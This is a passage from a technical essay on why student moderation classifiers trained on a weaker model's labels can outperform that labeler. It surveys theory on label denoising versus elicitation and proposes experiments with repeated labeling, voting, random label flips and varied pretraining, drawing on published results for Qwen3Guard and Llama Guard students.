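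### Two reasons for dropping an error

The formula has no term for why the student can't reproduce *Qe*. If the student gives similar jokes similar scores, as almost any smooth model would, the labeler's inconsistent verdicts on jokes about spoilers end up in *Qe* through label denoising. If the student's pretrained features represent veiled and open threats in the same way, the labeler's habit of approving veiled threats also ends up in *Qe*, but through elicitation.

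The expansion condition in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) comes closer to describing which errors a student will correct. It requires the mislabeled items to have many correctly labeled neighbors. Neighbors can be paraphrases or texts that a model represents similarly. A student that treats neighbors alike can't copy an item's wrong label without also getting its correctly labeled neighbors wrong.

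A number *c* measures how strongly the two groups are connected. If *c* is 0.8, any group that makes up half of the correctly labeled items must have at least 40% of the mislabeled items as neighbors. (The theorem needs this only for fairly large groups that the student's own verdicts could pick out.) For a student that always gives neighbors the same verdict, and under some further conditions:

student's error ≤ its disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3*c*/2)

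Here α is the labeler's error rate. Without expansion, *c* is 0 and the formula reduces to the obvious limit, the sum of the labeler's errors and the student's disagreements. Once *c* exceeds 2/3, the last term becomes negative.

Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews, using a very crude labeler. It called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The limits below come from a slightly tighter version of the formula, and the student's errors are the worst of five runs:

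| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion (*c*) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Labeler's error | 11% | 33% |
| Limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

Where expansion was strong, the student corrected most of the labeler's mistakes. Where it was weak, the student did slightly worse than the labeler.

If a text's neighbors are its paraphrases, expansion favors label denoising. Expansion then means that the labeler would often get a mislabeled text right if someone reworded it, and a mistake that disappears with rewording is a random error. Lang and colleagues point out that their labeler is deterministic, but its mistakes, like those of a language model at temperature zero, can still be scattered across similar texts.

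However, the student could treat paraphrases alike only because of SentenceBERT's pretraining. A student that only counted words could copy the labeler perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". The SentenceBERT student was wrong on only 16% of the negative and 29% of the positive reviews that the labeler had left unlabeled, none of which were in its training data. It must have connected "horrible" with other ways of saying that a film is bad, which looks much more like elicitation.

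The size of the neighborhoods matters too. Suppose a labeler misses most posts that reveal a home address. If the only neighbors of such a post are other posts with addresses, most of them also have the wrong label and expansion fails. If pretraining has placed these posts near posts with passwords and bank details, which the labeler flags correctly, expansion may hold, in which case the same theorem describes elicitation.

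### Gains without pretraining

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can beat its labeler without any pretraining. Both models are two-layer networks whose first layer has random weights, and training adjusts only the second layer. The labeler is a small network trained as well as possible on correct scores, so its errors come only from its size. The student is much larger and learns from the labeler's scores.

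The student wins if training stops early enough, because it learns broad patterns in the scores long before fine ones. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give the share of each pattern that the student has learned after training for a time *t*:

share learned = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and *r* is how fast the student learns the pattern, which depends on how prominent the pattern is in the student's features. At *t* = 5, the student has learned over 99% of a pattern with a speed of 1 but only about 5% of one with a speed of 0.01. If the correct scores consist of broad patterns and much of the labeler's error consists of fine ones, the student learns the right answers before it copies most of the mistakes. With unlimited training, it copies those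 mistakes too, and its error rises to the labeler's.

This improvement has a limit. If we scale the correct scores so that their average square is 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the labeler's. A labeler with an error of 0.1 could have a student with an error of 0.01, but no lower. Oliveira and Paquette find that a student can come within a constant factor of this limit when the correct scores follow a single kind of pattern. Their calculation replaces the random networks with an approximation that closely matches simulations. When the correct scores mix several kinds of pattern, there may be no stopping time that suits them all, and the improvement can be smaller.

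This effect can also occur without early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses the same kind of network but trains the student until it stops improving on its labels. A limited number of labels and a limited network size are enough for the student to outperform its teacher.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study an even simpler case, ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty that keeps its weights small so that it doesn't fit the noise in its training data too closely. The best penalty for the labeler equals the variance of the noise times the number of features, divided by the number of training items. With a variance of 1, 500 features and 2,000 items, it is 0.25. A student of the same kind can beat the labeler only if the labeler's penalty is below 0.25. In that case the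 labeler has fitted some of the noise, and a student trained on 2,000 new items can remove part of it by applying a small penalty of its own.

A penalty can also help for a reason unrelated to noise. In an example from Li and Cai, the correct score is 1, the labeler gives 2, and the penalty halves every score the student learns. The student therefore gives 1, but it would have given 0.5 if the labeler had been right. It beats its labeler by correcting an exaggeration, without averaging out random errors or using any knowledge of the task. It also beats the same student trained on gold labels, so performance gap recovered can't be a sensible measure of elicitation here.

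*From Linear to Nonlinear* describes a case that matters more for moderation. Some items contain an easy clue to the right answer, some a hard clue, and some both. The labeler is a linear network that can use only the easy clue, so it does no better than guessing on items that have only the hard one. The student is a more flexible network that starts from random weights.

When an item has both clues, the labeler is usually right because of the easy one. The student learns from these items that the hard clue also predicts the answer, and uses that clue on items where the labeler was guessing. With enough items that have both clues, the student becomes almost perfectly accurate while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. In the experiments, training the student until it fit every label raised its error back to about the labeler's level. With much less data, the student memorizes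 individual items and may do very well or badly, depending on how many it has.

A moderation student could do something similar. Suppose many posts contain both an open threat and a home address, and the labeler flags them because of the threat. The student may learn to associate addresses with harm and then flag posts that contain only an address. It would then catch posts that the labeler misses, but it would have learned this from the labels rather than from pretraining. Before crediting elicitation for such a correction, a developer should check whether the feature the labeler overlooks often appears in posts it flags for another reason.

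### Gains that need pretraining

Moniri and Hassani also describe two mechanisms that do depend on what the student already knows. One changes the penalty in ridge regression, making it lighter along a direction in the student's features that comes from pretraining and partly matches the correct direction. The student can beat a labeler with the best possible penalty only when the match is good.

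Their third mechanism is the closest to elicitation. The correct score is the sum of an easy part and a hard part:

correct score = easy part(*x* · β₁) + hard part(*x* · β₂)

Each part depends on how far an item *x* lies along one direction, β₁ or β₂. The labeler starts from random weights and learns only the easy direction. The student has already learned the hard direction in pretraining, and one training step on the labeler's scores adds the easy one without erasing the hard one. Moniri and Hassani compare this to holding a conversation in a new language, where a student that can already reason can learn vocabulary from a labeler. In moderation, a student that can already recognize veiled threats might learn a platform's rules from the labeler.

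The theorem shows that the student's weights align with both directions, but not that the student has lower error than the labeler. The weights might also stop aligning with the hard direction if the student trained on the labels for too long.

In Wu and Sahai (2025), *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, the student can reproduce all of the labeler's errors, so the projection formula would predict no gain. Yet the student becomes almost perfectly accurate, while its labeler does barely better than chance. This requires features in which the correct direction is already prominent, which Wu and Sahai interpret as the result of pretraining, and a very large number of labels. The student fits every label in its training data, but on new items the prominent direction outweighs what it learned from the labeler's mistakes.

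*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls pretraining an essential prerequisite. It proves that a student starting from random weights learns almost nothing in its setting, while one that starts close enough to the correct direction improves until the labeler's bias stops it. The proof guarantees this improvement only for students that start within roughly 0.6 to 6 degrees, depending on the type of network, although in simulations about 50 degrees was close enough.

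The two groups study different tasks, so this need not contradict the results on random features. In Yao and colleagues' setting, the concept is so hard that a student without pretraining fails even with correct labels. They acknowledge that students can beat their labelers without pretraining in other settings, but argue that pretraining is what matters for language models in practice. The explanation for a moderation student therefore depends on how much of the concept of harm it could learn from the labels alone. This could differ between categories of the same policy, because spotting slurs may require very little pretraining, while recognizing a veiled threat may require a lot.

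### Identical labels, identical student, opposite results

Even the existence of a gain is something that nobody can read off the labels and the student. Li and Cai prove this with an example that involves two labelers, but one is enough to make the point. Each item has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The labeler's scores and the student's scores are the same in two possible worlds, which differ only in what the correct scores are:

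| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score | *u*/2 + *v* | −*u*/2 − *v* |
| Labeler's score | 2*u* + *z* + *v* | 2*u* + *z* + *v* |
| Student's score | 2*u* + *z* | 2*u* + *z* |
| Labeler's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |

Each error is the sum of the squared coefficients that remain after subtracting the correct score. In world A, the labeler is off by 1.5*u* + *z*, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student is off by 1.5*u* + *z* − *v*, so its error is 4.25. In world B, the labeler is off by 2.5*u* + *z* + 2*v*, for an error of 11.25, and the student is off by 2.5*u* + *z* + *v*, for an error of 8.25.

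Training on the labels therefore raises the error by 1 in world A and lowers it by 3 in world B. The student's disagreement with its labels is exactly 1 in both, so we can't use it to tell the worlds apart. Adding unlabeled items or training more students wouldn't help either. Li and Cai prove that without gold labels, any method of deciding whether there is a gain will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

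The example is extreme, because a model that gave every item a score of 0 would have an error of only 1.25 in either world. But the same ambiguity can arise with a good labeler. Suppose *u* shows whether a post contains an open threat, *z* whether its tone is angry and *v* whether it reveals a home address. The labeler and student give the same scores as before. If the correct score is 2*u* + 0.9*v*, the labeler gives addresses nearly the right weight, and its error is 1.01 while the student's is 1.81. If the correct score is 2*u* + 0.1*v*, the labeler gives addresses too much weight and the student does better because it can't detect them, so the labeler's error is 1.81 and the student's is 1.01. We can't tell which model is better without knowing how harmful it is to reveal an address.

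The one exception is when the student can produce the correct scores, because its floor is then zero and its misfit equals its gain. But a developer needs gold labels to confirm that the student can do this. The number of gold labels needed to tell a gain from a loss grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels.

These calculations use squared errors and a student with fixed features. Moderation students usually train on yes-or-no labels, and fine-tuning changes their features as well as the weights on them. Li and Cai's results cover fine-tuning only if the weights stay close enough to their starting values for the model to behave almost linearly, and all their experiments use synthetic data. According to Moniri and Hassani, Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when they let the features change. A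 developer therefore shouldn't expect these formulas to predict how much a real student will outperform the model that labeled its data.

Gold labels are necessary even without these simplifications. With yes-or-no verdicts, researchers can count how often the student and the labeler disagree, but they need gold labels to find out which is right. A student that disagrees with its labeler on 8% of items could be anywhere from 8 percentage points less accurate than the labeler to 8 points more accurate.

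### Change the errors, then change the student

Gold labels can show that the student beats the labeler, but not why. To find out why, a developer has to run experiments. In the projection formula, the gain depends on the labeler's errors and on which patterns of scores the student can produce, so the experiments should change one of these at a time.

One experiment would train the same student on labels with different errors, for example by replacing scattered mistakes with the same number of consistent ones. If the gain disappears, the student was removing only scattered mistakes. A second experiment would keep the labels fixed and change the student, for instance to a version with less pretraining. If the gain shrinks, pretraining contributed to it.

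Both experiments are needed because either one alone could mislead. Weaker pretraining could reduce a gain that comes from denoising, since a student may need pretraining simply to recognize that two jokes are alike. A student may also correct consistent mistakes because it learned a second clue from the labels, as in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. It would then pass a test for elicitation without using any pretrained knowledge.

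Changing the student also changes its floor. Suppose the labeler's error is 0.10, and two students each drop 0.06 of it and inherit 0.04. The student with good pretraining has a floor of 0.02, and the one without pretraining has a floor of 0.08. Adding the inherited error gives totals of 0.06 and 0.12, so only the pretrained student beats the labeler, although both dropped the same amount of its error. A developer who looked only at the gains would wrongly conclude that pretraining had helped the student reject the labeler's mistakes.

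The developer can avoid this by also training each student on gold labels and subtracting that error from the student's error when trained on the labeler's labels. In the example, this gives 0.04 for both students. For real classifiers the subtraction is only approximate, but it separates a student that is better at the task in general from one that is better at ignoring its labeler's mistakes.

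## Testing the labels: resampling, voting and replacing errors

A developer can learn a lot about a student's lead over its teacher by changing the labels and keeping the student fixed. Step 3 below needs gold labels for a whole training set, but the other three steps need them only for held-out items.

### Step 1: label the same items many times

Take 1,000 held-out items with gold labels and have the labeler label each one many times, varying the random seed and the wording of the prompt. Suppose the items fall into three groups:

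| Items | Chance that each label is right | Mistakes with a single label | Mistakes after a long vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 97% | 27 | 0 |
| 60 | 60% | 24 | 0 |
| 40 | 5% | 38 | 40 |
| **All 1,000** | | **89 (8.9%)** | **40 (4.0%)** |

A vote over many labels settles on the labeler's most common answer for each item. That answer is wrong on 4.0% of items, which is the labeler's systematic error. The other 4.9 points of its 8.9% single-label error are random. A student that averages out the random error perfectly but corrects nothing else should have an error of about 4.0%.

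Voting requires many labels per item because the results for the 60 contested items stabilize slowly as labels are added. The vote is wrong on 5.9% of items with 5 labels per item, 5.3% with 15, and 4.1% with 101.

Counting how often the labeler changes its answer is not enough to show how much of its error is random. In this example, two runs would disagree on about 8.5% of items. If the labeler were right 40% of the time instead of 60% on half of the contested items, the runs would disagree exactly as often, but the single-label error would be 9.5% and the vote's error 7.0%, so only 2.5 points would be random. Telling these cases apart requires gold labels.

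At temperature zero, changing the seed barely changes the labels, so exposing the scattered mistakes requires rewording the prompt. At higher temperatures, rewording can also take fewer runs than repeating the same prompt. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, GPT-3.5 sorted questions into six topics and got 71.1% right when it gave each a single label. Over five runs with the same prompt, at least one label was right for 77.6% of the questions. With five differently formatted prompts, this rose to 83.8%, about the same as with 40 runs of one prompt (84.3%).

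The rewordings have to mean the same thing. This is easy with a short prompt. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), for example, used three versions of a request to say whether a text is toxic, yes or no. Preserving the meaning of a full moderation policy is harder. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had three people check each rewritten policy on six points, including its scope and exceptions. When the researchers deliberately switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, so developers could easily mistake the effect of a careless paraphrase for labeler error. Developers can also reword the items, if someone checks that the gold labels still apply.

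The split is worth calculating twice, once with only the original prompt and once across all the wordings. If the original prompt doesn't mention home addresses, the labeler will miss them in nearly every run, and the student's training labels will consistently contain that mistake. A vote across several prompts might remove the mistake, but it is still a systematic error in the training data.

### How stable and how biased language-model labels are

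In most experiments with repeated labels, a language model judges which of two chatbot answers is better, not whether a text is harmful. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. Two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the pairs on average. The verdict never changed on 40 of the pairs, and on the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar split between stable and contested questions at temperature 1, with an average disagreement of about 14%. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of outcomes changed on an identical rerun, but the two chatbots being compared were chosen because they were almost evenly matched. Harm labels are probably steadier, since most texts on a platform are not borderline.

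Weng and colleagues had four small commercial models read records of AI agents' actions and judge, at temperature zero, whether each record complied with a safety policy. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. Between 18% and 43% of all flips were on clear cases. For a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewriting the policy caused no more flips than rerunning the prompt did, though 31% of its flips were on clear cases. Half of the records in the main test set were ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the collection they came from, so ordinary data would probably produce fewer flips.

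A total error close to the 8.9% in the example is realistic for a cheap, recent labeler. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, compared GPT-5-Nano's verdicts with human labels on two public collections of prompts and responses. The verdicts and labels differed on 8.1% of 16,422 pairs in one collection and 7.0% of 11,708 in the other. Some of these differences may come from the model and the annotators following different policies. Without repeated labels, we can't say how much of the error is random.

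Systematic errors can be very large in smaller models. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three open models with 7 billion parameters label tweets at temperature zero:

| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
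| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr labeled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, exactly the true share, because its misses and false alarms happened to cancel out. Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Asking for reasoning first cut Zephyr's missed hate speech to 20.2% but slightly raised the other two models' misses.

Uneven errors also appear in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), where a language model relabeled 7,838 texts and differed from the human annotators on 13.6% of them. It labeled 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as non-hateful. The model's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 18% of the non-hateful texts and missed about 8% of the hateful ones.

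Error rates also vary by the kind of harm. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models judge explicit harm, such as violence, better than they judge advice in regulated fields, such as finance. A developer should therefore split the error separately for each important category.

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "random" and "systematic" differently. They call an error systematic if it comes from ambiguity in the task, and random if it comes from the annotator. They estimate the two parts by comparing the model's error rate with that of people who follow the same instructions. A blind spot that one model shows on every run would therefore count as random, even though voting across those runs would not remove it.

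### Step 2: compare the student with a vote

If the student beats a single label but not a long vote, denoising is enough to explain its lead, as it would be for a student with a 6% error rate in the example. But denoising may not be the cause, because the student could have corrected half of the 40 systematic mistakes and kept many of the random ones. If an item-by-item comparison shows that the student and the vote corrected mostly the same mistakes, denoising is the better explanation.

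Next, the developer should train a new student on the voted labels, using the same items and settings. If the first student beat the labeler by averaging out its random errors, the new one should have little or no lead over the vote. If it still has a clear lead, something other than the labeler's run-to-run noise explains it. The test only works if voting noticeably improves the labels. Ye and colleagues' student kept most of its lead after a vote among several labelers, but the vote had raised the labelers' accuracy by less than a point.

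*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* contains most of this comparison for ordinary text classification. GPT-3.5 labeled the training texts for six tasks, and a small pretrained model, RoBERTa, learned from its single labels (a version pretrained on biomedical text was used for the medical task). The test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task | Single label | Vote of five | Student | Same model, gold labels |
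|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question topics | 77.2 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 97.8 |
| Medical abstracts | 63.4 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 95.4 | 95.4 | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| Parts of medical abstracts | 65.9 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 84.5 |
| Banking requests | 68.9 | 69.0 | 72.4 | 93.3 |

The student beat both the single label and the vote on all six tasks, although its lead on medical abstracts was only about four texts out of 2,888. The vote barely changed accuracy, so GPT-3.5's run-to-run noise can't explain the larger leads. But all five votes used the same prompt, so voting couldn't remove mistakes that depend on the prompt's wording. The student had also trained on thousands of texts from the same source as the test, and the researchers used validation sets to choose its settings.

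In *RED-CT* (Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues, 2025), student classifiers beat the language model's labels in six of eight tests. The researchers had added measures to improve the training, so the result doesn't show how well the students would have done with the raw labels alone.

Lu and Smith (2025) are more pessimistic in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*. They also trained RoBERTa, using labels from Qwen2.5 models. When RoBERTa classified tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, its accuracy was 91.1% after training on gold labels and 83.9% after training on labels from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding more labels soon stopped helping, which they attribute to systematic errors. They don't report the Qwen models' own accuracy, so we can't tell whether any RoBERTa classifier beat the model that labeled its training data.

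To repair the labels, the researchers labeled the tweets several times with different examples in the prompt, then used human labels for the tweets whose labels changed. This raised the student's F1, averaged over the three classes, from 56.5 to 74.1, close to the 75.2 it reached when trained only on gold labels. Replacing the labels whose probabilities were least certain raised F1 only to 61.4. Unstable labels therefore seem to have caused much of the student's loss in F1. Voting among the repeated labels might have raised F1 less than human labels did, because human labels also correct tweets where the labeler's most common answer is wrong.

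Beating the vote doesn't prove elicitation, because the vote may use too few labels. In the example, a student with an error of 5% beats a vote of five labels, which is wrong on 5.9% of items, but doesn't beat a vote of 101 labels.

Voting combines only labels for the same item, however many there are, while the student averages over similar items. A labeler might flag one harmless joke in every run because it contains the name of a notorious murderer, yet judge 14 similar jokes correctly. Voting would keep this mistake, but a student that treats all these jokes alike would correct it. If 15 of the 40 systematic mistakes in the example were of this kind, a student could reach an error of 2.5% by averaging alone.

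The student may also have learned a second clue from the labels, as in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, or benefited from information about how common harmful content is in the source of the test data. Any of these could make its error rate lower than the vote's without elicitation.

### Step 3: replace the labeler's mistakes with random ones

This step needs a training set with gold labels, which could be a public one. The developer runs the labeler on it and measures the share of harmful items it passes and the share of harmless items it flags. They then create a second set by flipping the gold labels at random at those two rates. Both sets contain about the same number of each kind of mistake, but the mistakes in the second set follow no pattern. The developer trains the same student on each set. They also train it on the gold labels to find out how many mistakes the student makes when its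 training labels have no errors.

In the example, a student that only averages should have about 4 points more error when trained on the labeler's labels than when trained on the randomly flipped ones, because it copies the labeler's systematic mistakes. If it rejects some of those mistakes, the difference should be smaller. A small difference can also mean that the labeler made few systematic mistakes, so interpreting the result also requires the split from step 1. Repeating the random flips with several seeds shows how much the student's score depends on chance.

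A test that matches only the labeler's overall error rate would be misleading. The labeler in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* was wrong on 13.6% of texts, but flipping 13.6% of each class would create more misses and fewer false alarms than the labeler did, which would change how readily the student flags text. The Qwen team saw such a change when it doubled the share of safe examples in its training data and the model began to pass some borderline items it had previously flagged.

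Very uneven error rates can distort the comparison even when the random flips match them. At Mistral's rates for hate speech, random flips would mark 60% of harmless tweets as hateful. A student trained on those labels would flag nearly everything at a threshold of 0.5, and the ideal threshold would be about 0.78. The developer should therefore compare the students at the same false-positive rate on benign content.

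The flips can also match the labeler's error rate within each category of harm, which shows how much damage comes from the labeler being worse at some categories than others. But if the labeler misses 60% of posts that reveal a home address, flipping 60% of those labels makes the wrong label the most common one, and averaging can't correct that.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested how the pattern of labeling mistakes affects the student. They started with SciQ, a dataset of science questions, and used a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family to turn each question into a list of numbers. The labeler was a linear probe that could use only the first part of each list. It learned from 10,000 gold labels and then labeled another 13,000 questions. The student was a linear probe that could use the whole list, so it could imitate the labeler perfectly by ignoring the extra numbers.

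They compared three kinds of label:

- With the labeler's own labels, the student was not substantially better than the labeler and copied many of its mistakes.
- With gold labels flipped at random to the same accuracy, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels.
- With labels from a probe that used 300 numbers, plus random flips, the student came close to that probe's accuracy before the flips.

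The last result is almost pure label denoising. The student removed the random mistakes the researchers had added but kept roughly the error the probe had made on its own.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned language models on six sets of labels with the same accuracy. One set contained a weaker model's real mistakes. In each of the others, they flipped gold labels either at random, on the longest texts, on the shortest texts, on the items where a strong model trained on gold labels was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently right. The share of the performance gap that the students recovered varied widely between sets. Students trained on random flips often kept improving throughout training. Those trained on flips in the longest texts quickly learned the pattern of errors. Those trained on the weaker model's real mistakes often improved at first and then began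 to copy them.

In the most extreme version, every question included a sentence that stated the labeler's verdict and asked the student for its opinion. The average performance gap recovered fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 without the sentence. The confidence loss raised it only to 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The students had the same pretraining in both cases, so knowing the task was not enough once copying the labeler became trivial. A moderation student never sees its labeler's verdict at test time, but some of the labeler's habits, such as passing anything phrased as fiction, might be nearly as easy to copy.

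### Step 4: test the student where the vote is wrong

The last step is to score the student only on held-out items that the vote gets wrong. In the example, these are the 40 items that the labeler gets right 5% of the time. A student that only averages out noise in the labels should get very few of them right, and one with elicited knowledge should get more.

A student will correct some of the vote's mistakes by chance. With only two possible verdicts, disagreeing with a wrong vote always gives the right answer, so a student that disagreed with the vote on a random 5% of all items would correct about 5% of the vote's mistakes. We should therefore compare how often the student disagrees when the vote is wrong with how often it disagrees when the vote is right. Suppose the vote is wrong on 40 of 1,000 items, and the student disagrees on 30% of those and 2% of the rest. It corrects 12 mistakes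 and makes about 19 new ones, so its error rate is 4.7%, compared with 4.0% for the vote. But it is 15 times as likely to disagree when the vote is wrong, and you wouldn't see this from total error rates alone.

Here too, the student and the vote should have the same false-positive rate on benign content. Otherwise, a student that just flags more content will appear to correct missed harm.

The vote also needs enough labels per item to identify the items the labeler usually gets wrong. With five labels per item, the vote would be wrong on about 59 items, including 19 contested ones that the labeler usually gets right. A student that only averages could correct many of those 19. To save money, the developer can label everything five times and then collect 100 more labels for each item the vote got wrong. In the example, this takes about 11,000 labels instead of the 101,000 needed to label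 every item 101 times.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that even carefully made gold sets contain wrong labels. If 10 of the 1,000 gold labels are wrong and the vote is right on those items, the vote will appear to have made 50 mistakes instead of 40, and a student that is also right on them will appear to be wrong. New annotators should recheck the items where the vote disagrees with the gold label, mixed with an equal number of other items, without seeing any model's label.

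Few of the gold labels in an ordinary test set are useful for this step. If the student gets 12 of the 40 items right, its true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 45%. Narrowing this to about 10 points either way takes around 80 such items, and so about 2,000 gold labels. If only a tenth of the vote's mistakes involve home addresses, the same precision for that category would take about 20,000 randomly chosen items. Deliberately collecting posts with addresses would be cheaper.

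Testing whether the student beats the vote overall takes fewer labels, because people need to judge only the items on which the student and the vote disagree. If the two disagree on 3% of 10,000 unlabeled items, 300 gold labels are enough.

### What explains Qwen3Guard's gain?

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes an improvement to denoising without testing that explanation. Before relabeling its data, the Qwen team added a "controversial" label for borderline items. It split the data in half, trained a strict and a lenient model on each half, and had them label the other half. The team labeled an item controversial when the two models disagreed.

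After a new split, the team corrected each half's labels with models trained on the other half, a step it calls label distillation. A student with 4 billion parameters improved as follows, depending on whether controversial items counted as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose):

| Items | Average gain in F1, strict | Average gain in F1, loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| Responses | 0.50 | 0.76 |

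The evidence for a general improvement is weakest for prompts in strict mode, where F1 rose by 3.3 points on ToxicChat and the changes on the other six test sets add up to zero. In loose mode, results on prompts improved on every set. The comparison includes no range across training runs, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Relabeling may also have changed how many items counted as controversial, which would shift how readily the student flags content in both modes. Some of the gain could also come from knowledge that the relabeling model, Qwen3-32B, acquired in pretraining.

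The team could first test its explanation with the votes it already has from the original labeling. If distillation removed noise, it should mostly have changed labels on which the original models were divided. If it often changed unanimous labels, and human annotators agree with the changes, it was correcting systematic mistakes. Collecting more votes per item, with several prompt wordings (step 2), would provide a stronger test. If a student trained on the resulting labels gained as much as it did from distillation, noise removal would be enough to explain the gain. If it gained much less, the team could check the distilled labels on human-annotated items where the larger vote is wrong, as in step 4.

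## Testing the student: changing what it knew before training

Changing the labels shows which of the labeler's mistakes a student corrects. To test whether pretraining made those corrections possible, a developer has to vary the student's pretraining while keeping the labels fixed.

### Six students with the same labeler

The closest existing experiment comes from Cruz Filho and colleagues, who trained six students, including DistilBERT, on prompts from the same collection of about 97,000. Nearly all the prompts had labels from Llama Guard 3. Three of the students had no pretraining. The simplest was a logistic regression on counts of words and letter sequences. The other two, TextCNN and BiLSTM, were older kinds of neural network with about 4 million parameters and random starting weights. The pretrained students were MiniLM (22 million parameters), DistilBERT (66 million) and Qwen2.5-0.5B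 (500 million).

The F1 scores below are averages over seven categories of harm, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Model | Pretrained | F1, adversarial prompts | F1, clean prompts | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (labeler) | Yes | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
| Word counts | No | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |
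| TextCNN | No | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) |
| BiLSTM | No | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) |
| MiniLM | Yes | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) |
| DistilBERT | Yes | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |

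On the adversarial prompts, every pretrained student beat every student without pretraining, and DistilBERT and MiniLM also scored above the labeler. We would expect this pattern if elicitation were the explanation. But on the clean prompts, the word-count student scored highest of the six, and no student matched the labeler.

DistilBERT's lead over the labeler on the adversarial prompts is only 0.030, and the intervals overlap. The overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, since a paired test would be more sensitive. But a second training run could shift the scores by as much, since TextCNN scores 0.502 in this comparison and 0.534 in a later experiment that appears to use the same recipe. The adversarial set also contains no harmless prompts, so DistilBERT's tendency to flag more readily does little to lower its score there.

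Qwen, by contrast, flagged prompts less often than the labeler. It flagged 23 of the 600 harmless prompts, compared with the labeler's 29, but McNemar's test would count that difference as significant only if the two disagreed on fewer than ten of those prompts. Qwen also caught fewer of the harmful prompts, 70.8% compared with the labeler's 73.6%. A higher threshold for flagging would produce both results even if Qwen understood harm no better than the labeler.

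The pretrained students are also larger than the others and have newer designs, so pretraining isn't the only difference between them. MiniLM, the smallest pretrained student, raised as many false alarms as TextCNN and BiLSTM, so pretraining alone doesn't prevent false alarms. The formula for giving rare categories extra weight also differed between the word counts and the neural students. When Cruz Filho and colleagues removed the extra weights from TextCNN, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0%.

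On the clean prompts, DistilBERT trails the labeler in all seven categories. MiniLM leads only on sensitive information (0.424 to 0.389), which is also the only category where Qwen clearly leads (0.416). The researchers had corrected the training labels for this category, so both leads may come from the correction rather than from pretraining. Switching off all the corrections changed TextCNN's average scores by no more than about 0.02, but nobody repeated that test on the pretrained students.

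These results suggest that, with these labels, a student without pretraining has difficulty matching the labeler on adversarial prompts. They don't support either explanation of why a student might outperform its labeler.

### One design, with and without pretraining

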